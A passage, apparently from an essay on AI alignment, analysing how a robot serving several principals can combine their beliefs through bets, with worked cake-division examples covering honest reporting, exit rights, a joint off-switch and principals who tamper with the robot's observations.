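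Work from 2026 has not removed these obstacles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats getting honest feedback from raters as an unsolved problem, because they can act strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies strategyproof voting rules to AI alignment, including *random dictatorship*, in which a lottery picks the person whose wishes count. In the cake example, this rule gives Alice and Bob 15 each.

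A more promising approach is to make lying reduce a person's own reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that learns what several people want by watching them work. If their own work matters little compared with what the robot will do later, they can act misleadingly to influence it, and only trivial rules such as dictatorship prevent this. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, showed that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work, because pretending would then lose them too much of that reward.

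Money could do the same for beliefs. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility, and each owner has to give charity $17 times the square of their forecasting error. By her own beliefs, Alice expects to pay about $1.50 if she is honest and at least $3.60 if she lies enough to change the robot's policy. The lie gains her only 2 units of cake, so she no longer benefits from it if Bob is honest. If both owners are honest, each expects about 25.5 units of utility, still well above the 20 from an even split. Two states sharing a powerful AI system would need much larger payments and somebody to collect them.

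### Keeping to the deal

Owners who report their beliefs honestly may still regret the bet. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the robot, so he would gain by unplugging it and taking a slice. Critch and Russell noted that their rule could make negotiations more successful only if the principals stay willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

The owners will never both want to change the deal, as long as they learn only what the robot observes and both have positive weights. After every observation, the robot maximises a weighted sum of their updated expected utilities, so any change that helped one would hurt the other. The deal could still break down if one owner can leave or force new terms.

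If Alice knows that Bob will walk away from a red cake, she has no reason to give up a green one. The bet is best ex ante only if both can commit themselves to it. Suppose the robot can cut pieces of any size, and each owner's utility rises evenly from 0 to 20 over the first half of the cake and from 20 to 30 over the second. Either owner can leave after seeing the colour and get something worth $d$ elsewhere, where $d$ is at most 20. To keep the loser from leaving, the robot has to hand over a piece worth $d$, which reduces the winner's utility to $30 - d/2$. Each owner therefore expects

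$$0.9\,(30 - d/2) + 0.1\,d = 27 - 0.35\,d.$$

| What a departing owner can get | Loser's share of the cake | Each owner's expected utility at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 27.0 |
| 5 | One-eighth | 25.25 |
| 10 | One-quarter | 23.5 |
| 20 | Half | 20.0 |

A right to leave protects the owner who loses the bet, but it makes the agreement worth less to both owners at the start because they can stake less. It also limits how far an owner's weight can fall. After a red cake, the robot has to raise Bob's running weight from 0.1 to 1/3, the lowest value at which it gives him any cake, and then choose a piece just large enough to keep him from leaving. If the robot divides more cakes later, it should update the weights from the raised value, so Bob permanently regains part of the weight he lost.

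A losing principal may stay in the agreement longer than an outsider would expect. If Bob still trusts his forecasts, he expects his weight to recover, as the losing principal on the frozen lake did for several moves. He is most likely to leave when he has stopped trusting his forecasts, when few decisions remain, or when something he considered impossible has happened and reduced his weight to zero.

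A couple could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. States have no such court, so they might build a system that no single member can stop, but then no member could stop it alone if it malfunctioned. A switch that works only if both owners press it would solve part of this problem. If Bob wanted to stop the robot only because he had lost a bet, Alice would refuse to press the switch, but both would press it if the robot set fire to the kitchen. However, Alice might also refuse if a fault harmed only Bob.

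### Principals who go on acting

Critch and Russell left to future work the more realistic case in which the principals continue to live and act in the same environment as their agent.

Alice could then win the bet by dyeing a green cake red before the robot reaches it, which would get her 30 instead of nothing. With a daily cake and beliefs of 60% and 40%, one dyed cake moves the log odds by 0.81 nats in her favour. If she were right, she would gain that much on average from ten days of honest observations. The advantage lasts into every later decision.

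Bob could include Alice's tricks in his beliefs about what the robot will see, but the model can't represent them properly. It assumes that the chance of each observation depends only on the state of the world and the robot's past actions. Alice's behaviour also depends on what the robot would have done in other circumstances. She has a reason to change the cake's colour if the robot bets, but leaves it alone if the robot always splits the cake. An engineer who looks for the best policy while treating the chance of a red cake as fixed will therefore overestimate what the bet is worth to Bob.
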